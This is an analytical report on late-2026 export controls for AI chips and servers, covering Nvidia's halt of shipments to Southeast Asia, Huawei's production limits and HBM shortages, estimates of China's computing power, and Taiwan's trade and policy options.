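A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners, including Dell and Super Micro, to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The partners told customers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026).

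The reported halt goes further than the law. BIS requires a licence for sales to these countries but does not ban them, and it exempts American buyers. It is unclear whether Nvidia also exempted American buyers. The newspaper's sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

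Nvidia had good reason to be cautious. *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (Bonifacic, 2026) says the company's board was investigating whether Nvidia had broken export control rules and had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Delaying an order costs some revenue, but another diverted shipment could bring a penalty or tighter rules. Alchip made a similar choice over Phytium in 2021.

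The halt also affects the Taiwanese manufacturers that build servers for the American brands. DIGITIMES writes that Southeast Asian data centres had supported Nvidia's Asian shipments for several years and that many would now face scrutiny.

### The review in Taiwan and a reported pause

On 4 December Nvidia notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its quarterly report on time. It also disclosed in the notice that it was re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules and how they might affect its accounts, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

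"Certain shipments in Taiwan" could mean servers that Nvidia's partners sold to Taiwanese buyers, as in the Keelung case, which would suggest a problem with a limited number of local customers. It could also mean goods that passed through Taiwan on their way elsewhere, which could involve much of Nvidia's supply chain. A review is not an admission that any shipment broke the rules. The delayed report may give more detail. *Nvidia Says It Is Re-Evaluating Some Taiwan Shipments of Controlled Chips* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the report's deadline as 9 December.

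The notice also described "material weaknesses" in Nvidia's controls over its financial reporting. Senior managers had failed to disclose conflicts of interest, and staff had not passed hotline complaints to the people who should have seen them. Nvidia withdrew its earlier conclusions that these controls worked, including those in its annual report for the year to January 2026. The weaknesses do not mean that its sales figures are wrong, but they matter for export controls because Nvidia's checks on customers rely on employees reporting problems honestly and managers acting on those reports. The charges against an Nvidia manager in the Keelung case concern this kind of failure.

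The Financial Times then reported a pause by Taiwanese server makers. Asus responded that its server business and deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal said its operations were normal, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026).

The report and the statements can both be true, because a company can hold back some orders for controlled chips while most of its servers continue to ship. Asus's reference to applicable rules is consistent with that. Asus and Compal are only two of many manufacturers, and both are smaller than Foxconn, so their statements are weak evidence about the whole industry. Listed companies have a strong incentive to reassure shareholders, but they also take a legal risk if they deny a serious interruption. The evidence up to 7 December is consistent with a partial pause and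 does not support the idea that Taiwan's server exports had stopped.

Investors feared something worse. Taiwan's main share index fell by as much as 5% on Monday 7 December before recovering slightly, according to Morningstar's *Taiwan Stocks Fall After Nvidia Says Re-Evaluating Shipments* (2026). TSMC lost 3.5% and ASE 5.2%. The circuit-board makers Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB and the chip-testing company King Yuan each fell by more than 9%. The smaller suppliers would probably find it harder than TSMC to replace lost Nvidia orders.

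Taiwan's economics ministry issued its own response on 6 December, saying that Taiwan and the United States were jointly investigating AI servers that had reached China through third countries and that Taipei was considering wider export controls (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). The criminal penalties the ministry had confirmed in October still had no starting date, so the joint investigations began under the old Taiwanese law.

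### Why checks in Taiwan matter more now

Before November, a smuggler could order servers in the name of a Malaysian or Indonesian company, and the manufacturer could ship them without a US licence if it believed the order was genuine. The smuggler then had to move the servers to China. Under the new rule, the shipment to Malaysia itself needs a licence, so the smuggler has to deceive BIS as well as the manufacturer, or name a different destination.

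The obvious alternatives are places still exempt from the licence requirement, including Taiwan and Japan. In the Keelung case, the new rule would not have required a licence for the original sale in Taiwan unless the supplier knew about the Chinese customers. The 50 servers allegedly sent on to Indonesia would now need a licence for that shipment, but the eight that went through Japan still would not if the exporter believed they would stay there.

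A US licence requirement also does little to stop a server at a Taiwanese port, because customs officers there need grounds in Taiwanese law. Until Taiwan adds AI servers to its controlled goods list, enforcement depends more on the manufacturer's checks before the sale, visits to data centres in Taiwan and customs officers who notice odd paperwork.

The halt in Southeast Asia may add to that burden. Servers built for customers there need new buyers, and a distributor holding expensive unsold servers has a reason to check those buyers less carefully.

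Remote access creates another gap. If a data centre in Taiwan rented B300 servers to a company in Shanghai, no goods would leave the island, so Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act probably would not apply, even if Taiwan added AI servers to its export list. The American rule would apply above 12,000,000 TPP, but BIS would need the operator's records or help from Taiwanese officials to find out who was using the machines.

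### Cost and enforcement

Much of the rule's burden falls on companies that have nothing to do with smuggling. Operators in five countries must wait for licences that their American competitors do not need, and the delay is expensive when a building, power supply and loans are already in place. DIGITIMES's *美國緊縮晶片出口管制 亞洲AI資料中心投資恐踩煞車* (2026) warns that investment in Asian data centres could slow. Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

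BIS can reply that it has not banned these sales and that the exclusion lets American cloud companies keep providing computing power in the region. That helps customers in Malaysia who want to rent chips, but not a Malaysian company that wants to own a data centre. The exclusion is based on the reasonable assumption that an American parent is easier to supervise, but it also gives American companies a commercial advantage in countries whose cooperation Washington needs. The damage will depend largely on how quickly BIS processes applications.

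Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, BIS's capacity to enforce the rule, and the compliance costs. Eight servers allegedly went through Japan, which suggests that smugglers can move to a sixth country. The commerce secretary can add that country, but only after somebody has noticed the new route, and a worldwide requirement would impose the same costs on many more honest buyers. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the US control system. The threat could persuade a government to inspect its data centres, although a government that feels unfairly singled out may cooperate less.

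Remote access is in some ways easier to police than smuggling. The chips stay in a known building, the operator bills its customers, and somebody can count the machines. The operator also depends on future deliveries from Nvidia, so a threat to cut off its supply is serious. But the licence requirement depends on what the operator knows about its customer, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered elsewhere, much as Huawei allegedly obtained TSMC chips through Sophgo. BIS tells data centres to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Careful checks will catch poorly disguised customers, but an operator that earns most of its income from such customers has little reason to look hard.

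Existing operators may also challenge BIS's position on earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describes some of the agency's assertions about the legality of these deployments as "significant but contestable". A data centre that relied on the 2009 opinion can argue that BIS told the industry for years that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. BIS has a stronger case on transfers after 19 November, because the new text covers them explicitly.

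Enforcement will need investigators as well as legal powers. House Democrats are seeking records on whether US officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A licence requirement for Singapore would have given officials a reason to examine the buyer earlier, but the same agency would still have had to follow up on what it found.

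## What China can build without Taiwan at the end of 2026

Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI processors in 2026. Together they match about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year. About a third of the Huawei processors need foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese factories alone could supply the parts for roughly 990,000 processors, equal in computing power to 500,000 H100s.

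Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. If that share holds, China's total for 2026 is around 1.1 million H100 equivalents. (Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, or on 16-bit numbers for chips that do not support the shorter format.)

### Processors made with older machines

SMIC makes Huawei's new processors on a process called N+3, its most advanced in mass production. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines, which print very fine lines with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times, printing part of the pattern each time. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses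 for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work. Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. If defects occur evenly across the wafer, then for any other die

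yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137).

Huawei's best processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, for which the formula gives a yield of 18%. The new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, which raises the yield to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 50 good dies per wafer instead of 14. Huawei probably shrank the dies to get this increase and accepted a weaker chip as a result.

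On these assumptions, SMIC would need 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month, to make the dies for 1.5 million Ascend 950s. SemiAnalysis conservatively puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even with a yield of only 10%, Huawei would need less than a third of that capacity. SMIC has other customers, and N+3 probably accounts for only part of the total, but SMIC still seems to have more than enough capacity for Huawei's dies.

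In 2025, JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026, according to 3DTested. That is enough silicon for about 720,000 Ascend 950s, well below the 1.07 million that Epoch AI expects. If JP Morgan is right, processors could run short before memory does, but Huawei's recent dealings with its customers suggest that they won't.

### Memory is the tightest limit

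*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei asked prospective customers for its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This suggests that Huawei has more processor dies than HBM to pair with them, since extra memory would not help a company short of dies. Customers may also struggle to get HBM, because export controls forbid selling it to China as a separate part. They would have to buy it from a Chinese maker, use old stock or smuggle it.

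Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. Much of Huawei's production in 2025 used this stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026.

China's main hope for replacing it is CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory. By August 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Hess (2026) wrote in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT reportedly planned to start regular production although only 20% to 30% of its output worked. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and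 that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer.

Huawei has designed its processors around the memory shortage. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same dies. The 950PR probably uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei intends it for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves less data. The 950DT has HBM and is better at writing the answer, which requires the chip to fetch the model's parameters again for every word or part of a word.

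Epoch AI estimated output in 2026 by working out how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips it can equip:

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
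| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is Epoch AI's unit counts multiplied by each chip's speed. It adds up to 870,000, close to Epoch AI's own total. The amounts of smuggled memory are speculative, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Packaging is a smaller problem. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience in joining chips, and US controls cover little of the packaging equipment. But Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations, while SMIC's transistors will hardly shrink. Huawei will have to fit larger dies, or more of them, into each package, and one faulty part can ruin a whole package. It also plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but its AI chips will not use this until 2030. Nvidia will probably have stacked processors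 in 2028.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 processors in 2025, in line with SemiAnalysis's figure. Using SemiAnalysis's mix of models, their combined computing power equaled that of about 550,000 H100s. Huawei's unit count therefore rises by almost 90% in 2026, but its computing power by only about 60%, because an Ascend 950 is slower than a 910C on this measure.

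The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million processors in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, its computing output would be only 6% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed in a highly optimistic case that Huawei would produce two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to TrendForce.

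The share falls because Nvidia is also growing, and its chips are improving faster. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI also modelled a very favourable case for 2030, in which Chinese HBM capacity is 18 times what it was at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, which is less than Nvidia's output in 2026 but would still give China a great deal of computing power.

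### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Rubin

The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8,000 | 15,832 | 140,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 144 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 4.8 | 22 |

Huawei's newest chip has half the TPP of the H200 but almost as much bandwidth. (Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will mostly ship a version with 96 gigabytes in 2026 to save memory.) The comparison with Rubin depends on the work. To match one Vera Rubin rack, which has 72 processors, a customer would need

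for TPP: 72 × 140,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1,260 Ascend chips,

for memory bandwidth: 72 × 22 ÷ 4 = 396 chips,

for memory capacity: 72 × 288 ÷ 144 = 144 chips.

The first figure is the best guide for training a large model, while the second is more relevant to running one to answer users, where Huawei's chips compete best. Huawei's chips may also cost less. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300, which has twice the bandwidth, costs about $40,000, so the two would offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

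Power use is a larger disadvantage. Huawei is building a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects the size of the site's next building from satellite images and company documents. About 76,000 Ascend 950DTs there would need 135 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 1,260 chips in the example would use more than 2 megawatts. Nvidia estimates that 100 megawatts can power 40,000 Rubin processors, so its rack needs about 0.18 megawatts.

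China has abundant electricity, so it can bear this better than most countries. However, the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, on sale since 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks with optical links, whereas Nvidia connects the processors in a rack with copper cables. All 384 Huawei chips can send data at full speed at the same time.

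The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips. Their combined TPP equals that of about six and a half Vera Rubin racks. Huawei cannot connect every chip to all the others at full speed, so it links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, which does not show how fast the data arrives.

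This design suits "mixture of experts" models, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. An operator can spread the parts over thousands of chips, which then exchange very small messages. For other work, programmers have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's software makes that harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site. It could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

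DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Based on its specifications, it should reach 77%. Huawei's software could improve quickly as more Chinese developers use it and report faults. Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

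The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Huawei can build many of these large systems. Epoch AI expects 320,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in 2026, which would fill 39 SuperPoDs if all of them were used that way.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, gives the most complete breakdown of China's computing power by source. It counts the chips supplied through each route, mostly up to the end of 2025, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

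| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share | Main maker of the processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | TSMC |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | SMIC and TSMC |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | TSMC |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% | TSMC |

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable because it draws on the accounts of listed companies. The estimate for rented capacity is the least reliable because it combines a few known data centres with assumptions about others, including a large ByteDance project in Malaysia, and a multiplier for sites that nobody has found. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. Both totals are uncertain enough that the match could be partly luck.

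Other work roughly supports this count's total of 1.8 million chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000, but describes them as about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million. Epoch AI's customs-based data, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, suggest that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips.

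At the end of 2025, the rented, imported and smuggled groups made up 68% of the AI computing power available to China, and TSMC had made nearly all of their processors. TSMC had also made many of Huawei's Ascend processors. If every Ascend sold by then contained TSMC dies, the share that depended on TSMC would be 93%. Between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of China's available AI computing power therefore depended on processors from TSMC, whose advanced production was then almost entirely in Taiwan.

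That share probably fell in 2026. China's own designers should add about 1.1 million H100 equivalents during the year, mostly with dies from SMIC. Few licensed H200s have entered the mainland. Rented capacity may have grown just as fast, at least until the US rule of 19 November. Chips already installed will keep working whatever Taiwan decides, but a Chinese company that wants more computing power from TSMC-made chips needs new deliveries, either to itself or to the data centre it rents from.

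### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of export controls argue that the controls have pushed China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. AgentScout (2026), summarising a CSIS report, estimates that Chinese suppliers held about 10% of China's AI chip market in 2023 and projects that they will hold 50% in 2026. It concludes that the controls accelerated this change. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that the share had passed 50% by July 2026.

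Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is poor evidence of what China can build without Taiwan, because it rises when imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. If a country buys 90 foreign chips and 10 of its own, and a ban cuts the foreign ones to 10, the domestic share rises from 10% to 50%. Huawei's output did grow in 2025, but partly because it used TSMC dies and Korean memory.

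China began investing in its chip industry well before the controls. The state's main semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. The fund raised 204 billion yuan in 2019, a few months after the listing, and 344 billion in 2024. These larger rounds fit the view that controls added urgency, although China's economy and chip industry had also grown.

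Judging by their purchases, Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips as long as they could buy them. After the first chip thresholds in October 2022, they bought about 237,000 of Nvidia's A800s and H800s in a year. After the 2023 rules stopped those sales, they bought about 1.5 million H20s, for almost $18 billion. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China only after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and some of that money would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

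Washington then lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, which partly tested the opposite claim, that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. If American controls had been the only reason to buy Chinese chips, H20 imports should have recovered. Instead, Beijing restricted them. It was just as reluctant to admit the H200 in 2026. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year, so Beijing was giving up a great deal of computing power to protect its own industry. This fits the Institute for Progress's earlier argument that China would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sold. Still, Beijing might have been less determined if Washington had not first cut off Huawei and blocked sales of the H800 and H20.

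A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on selling lithography machines or HBM limits how many chips it can make for them, but the two sides also tend to treat all controls alike. Huawei currently has more customers than it can supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted this at its annual conference in September. More demand will therefore do little to raise its output until CXMT can make much more HBM, though it gives investors a reason to fund that expansion.

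Controls on finished chips have probably strengthened China's effort to make its own chips, but controls on equipment and memory have slowed it more. CSIS judged that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" the work of Huawei and SMIC. Since then, Huawei has made more chips each year but fallen further behind Nvidia, which supports that judgement.

### Sales abroad

Huawei does not appear to sell many AI systems outside China, though no public count exists. The Institute for Progress argued that Chinese companies cannot meet demand at home or abroad because they cannot make enough chips. Huawei has asked customers to supply their own memory, which suggests that this is still true. Any processors it exports also reduce the supply available to Chinese buyers.

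Huawei might export some processors anyway to win a government customer or to get foreign developers used to its software. If it sent a tenth of its 2026 output abroad, that would be 150,000 processors, with the combined computing power of about 88,000 H100s. Nvidia ships that much in less than two days.

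## How AI infrastructure could divide between the United States and China

Taiwan sold three times as much to China and Hong Kong as to the United States in 2020, but in November 2026 it sold two-thirds more to the United States than to China and Hong Kong. The table shows Taiwan's exports of all goods in billions of dollars, with each market's share of the total in brackets. Figures for full years are monthly averages.

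| Period | United States | China and Hong Kong | Southeast Asia (ASEAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 (14.6%) | 12.6 (43.9%) | 4.4 (15.4%) |
| 2024 | 9.3 (23.4%) | 12.6 (31.7%) | 7.3 (18.5%) |
| 2025 | 16.5 (30.9%) | 14.2 (26.6%) | 9.9 (18.6%) |
| November 2026 | 33.0 (35.6%) | 19.9 (21.5%) | 16.9 (18.2%) |

All the figures come from Taiwan's finance ministry. Taiwan's central bank (CBC) reprinted those for 2020, and Focus Taiwan reported those for 2025. The latest month's figures are from 張 (2026), *〈進出口統計〉連37紅！11月出口927.3億美元衝歷年次高 對歐美日皆創單月新高*. Most of the 2024 figures are calculated from 2025 growth rates, including ING's figure of 78% for the United States. Two categories, electronic components and information, communication and audio-video products, made up 83% of exports in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments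 Surge* (2026). The recent totals are therefore a fair guide to trade in chips and servers.

China's share of Taiwan's exports has fallen, but Taiwan's monthly sales to China and Hong Kong rose by 58% between 2020 and November 2026. They set a record in August, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026) reported. Chips and parts for electronics still make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). If that holds for Hong Kong too, the two bought about $16 billion worth of these goods in November. Higher memory prices have raised the recent figures somewhat, but most of the change in shares is due to American demand.

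Taiwan's server exports have shifted away from China much more than its chip exports. China and Hong Kong bought an average of 57% of Taiwan's exports of chips and data processing units between 2017 and 2022, but 30.9% in 2025, while the US share rose from 4% to 29.7%, according to the chart site Voronoi. The US share of server exports rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 78.9% in the first nine months of 2024, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs. China's share fell from 41.4% to 1.8%, Taiwan News reported. That 1.8% was worth about $280 million and included servers of every kind. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and Malaysia were the largest buyers of Taiwanese goods in the first half of 2025, and Taipei Times attributed the export growth to servers, graphics cards and chips.

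### What customs figures miss

Export records show only a shipment's first destination, and servers may then be sent on to another country. Mexico is the largest legal example. It imported $28.4 billion worth of servers from Taiwan, according to S&P Global (2026), and its own server exports are booming. Many of those servers end up in American data centres, so Taiwan's export figures understate American purchases.

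Other goods never pass through Taiwan. Taiwanese companies filled only 52.9% of their 2025 export orders with goods made at home, a record share, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's 2025 domestic production of export orders hits record 52.9%* (2026). They resold 71.5% of the goods they made abroad to third countries and shipped only 6.5% back to Taiwan, Taipei Times reported.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling could explain part of the $3.2 billion gap, but so could differences in how countries record trade. Importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they are sending it. A Malaysian server sold through Singapore would then appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's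 as an export to Singapore. The records also do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

Rented computing power leaves no customs record at all.

### Computing power by country

The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million in China at about the same time, which would be 12% of that total. Epoch AI derives a similar share for China, 10%, from customs data, compared with 72% for the United States. Its separate count of large chip clusters gave China 15% and the United States about three-quarters in May 2025.

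These shares count chips by location. If the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad is counted as theirs, they had 2.8 million, or 19% of the world total. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A Microsoft server in Malaysia counts as Malaysian by location and American by ownership, and its user may be in a third country.

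New production will widen the gap. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours tight controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that 2026 production will total 6.89 million B300 equivalents for chips designed by American companies and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is more than twice the top of that range, but still only about 6% of the American total. TSMC makes most of the American-designed chips in Taiwan.

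### What a Taiwanese ban could change

A ban on unauthorised exports of AI servers to China would reduce China's supply by roughly

chips diverted from Taiwan × share the ban newly stops × share that smugglers do not reroute.

Nobody has measured any of these three numbers. The two cases below are illustrations, not forecasts, based on the available figures and some guesses.

The low case assumes that the 74 servers in the Keelung smuggling case are a whole year's diversion from Taiwan. On 8-bit numbers they equal about 1,350 H100s. It also assumes that the ban newly stops only direct shipments to China, which were 16 of the 74 servers, or 22%, and that smugglers reroute three-quarters of what it stops:

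1,350 × 22% × 25% = about 75 H100 equivalents a year.

The high case starts from the top of the range in Epoch AI's study of smuggling, 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. Spread over the three years since the first chip controls, that is about 530,000 a year. No source gives Taiwan's share, so the case assumes a quarter, or 133,000. Customs officers in Keelung stopped 56 of the last 64 servers once they asked for a permit, which suggests a stopping rate of up to 88%. If smugglers then reroute only a quarter,

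133,000 × 88% × 75% = about 88,000 H100 equivalents a year.

The high result is more than a thousand times the low one, mainly because nobody knows how much leaves Taiwan illegally. Even the high figure is only about 8% of what Chinese designers should add in 2026. That amount would still matter to a laboratory or military unit that depended on those particular chips. The calculation also leaves out people deterred from smuggling by the prospect of prison.

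Taiwan's control over foundry orders probably matters more. Huawei obtained at least two million TSMC dies through a single customer, Sophgo. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies and has about 77% of an H100's speed, so the dies were equivalent to about 770,000 H100s over two years. That is more than four times the high case in each year.

### Four possible paths

| Path | Chip production | Server assembly and hosting | Users |
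|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan matches US controls and third countries need licences | TSMC for the United States and its partners, SMIC for China | Assembly in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States; hosting in the United States and licensed sites abroad; Huawei systems in China | American companies and licensed customers; Chinese companies mostly use Huawei chips |
| Controls stay partial | The same, but China keeps receiving some TSMC-made chips | The same assembly; smuggled servers in China and rented ones in countries with weak checks | Also Chinese buyers who can pay intermediaries |
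| Washington widens legal sales | TSMC for both sides, with SMIC as China's second source | Assembly mostly by Taiwanese firms; more Nvidia servers in China | Also Chinese companies with US licences, but no military users |
| Blockade or war | Arizona, South Korea and SMIC, as far as their own supplies last | Mexico and the United States until parts run out; existing data centres | Whoever already has the chips, possibly under government rationing |

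The first three can overlap. In 2026 the United States tightened licences for Southeast Asia while allowing H200 sales to China, and smuggling continued under both policies.

### Matching controls

Taiwan has promised to align its export rules with Washington's, and its economics minister has confirmed plans for criminal penalties. Companies are already adjusting to closer alignment with the United States. Gigabyte has held back some server orders for Southeast Asia while it waits for permits, 商傳媒 reported. The region accounts for 20–25% of its server business. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are assessing the effect on their own deliveries.

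Taiwan's exports to ASEAN fell by 8% between October and November, while its total exports fell by 4% and those to the United States rose slightly. This is the pattern one would expect if the new licence rule, which took effect on 19 November, had held up some servers. The evidence is weak because the figures include only 12 days under the rule and cover every kind of product.

Production in North America also makes this path easier for the United States. Wiwynn, a subsidiary of Wistron, expanded its server production in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 2024 and 2025 and announced a $150 million plant across the border in Texas, according to the Dallas Fed. American customers would get their servers even if officials in Taiwan were slow to issue permits.

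The main obstacle in Taiwan is fear of Chinese retaliation. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warns in 商傳媒 that China's April rules against foreign sanctions could expose Taiwanese engineers based in Shanghai to legal action or a ban on leaving China if the two sides' rules conflict. A server maker's Taipei office can refuse an order, but the company may have hundreds of employees in China, where police could act against them.

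The clearest sign that this path had begun would be a notice adding AI chips and servers to Taiwan's controlled goods list, with China as a restricted area for them. Unless the countries receiving the servers cooperated, the notice's main effect would be to make smugglers change their routes.

### The choices of Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states

Malaysia wants to host data centres for both the United States and China. It has land and power close to Singapore, and its customers include American cloud companies and ByteDance. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia grew by 89.6% in 2025, according to ING. In July 2025 the Malaysian government began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips, which gave it legal grounds to stop smugglers. The rule did not forbid data centres in Malaysia from renting those chips to Chinese customers.

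The November rule makes this position harder to keep, because it favours American operators and limits what any operator may rent to Chinese customers. Malaysia could accept a data-centre industry that is mostly American-owned, or seek licences for its own companies. It could also turn to Huawei, though Huawei has few processors to spare. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors, but her office withdrew the statement within a day.

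Owning chips has advantages over renting them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreign governments will hesitate to restrict a region that already owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. Malaysia would not have that protection if American companies owned most of the servers there, though it would keep the jobs and tax revenue.

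Singapore depends more on its reputation as a trading centre. Its prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers sent on to Malaysia. Singapore has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act against companies that lie to get around them. This lets it punish deception without formally siding with the United States, although it would not stop an honest sale to a Chinese customer that only Washington objected to.

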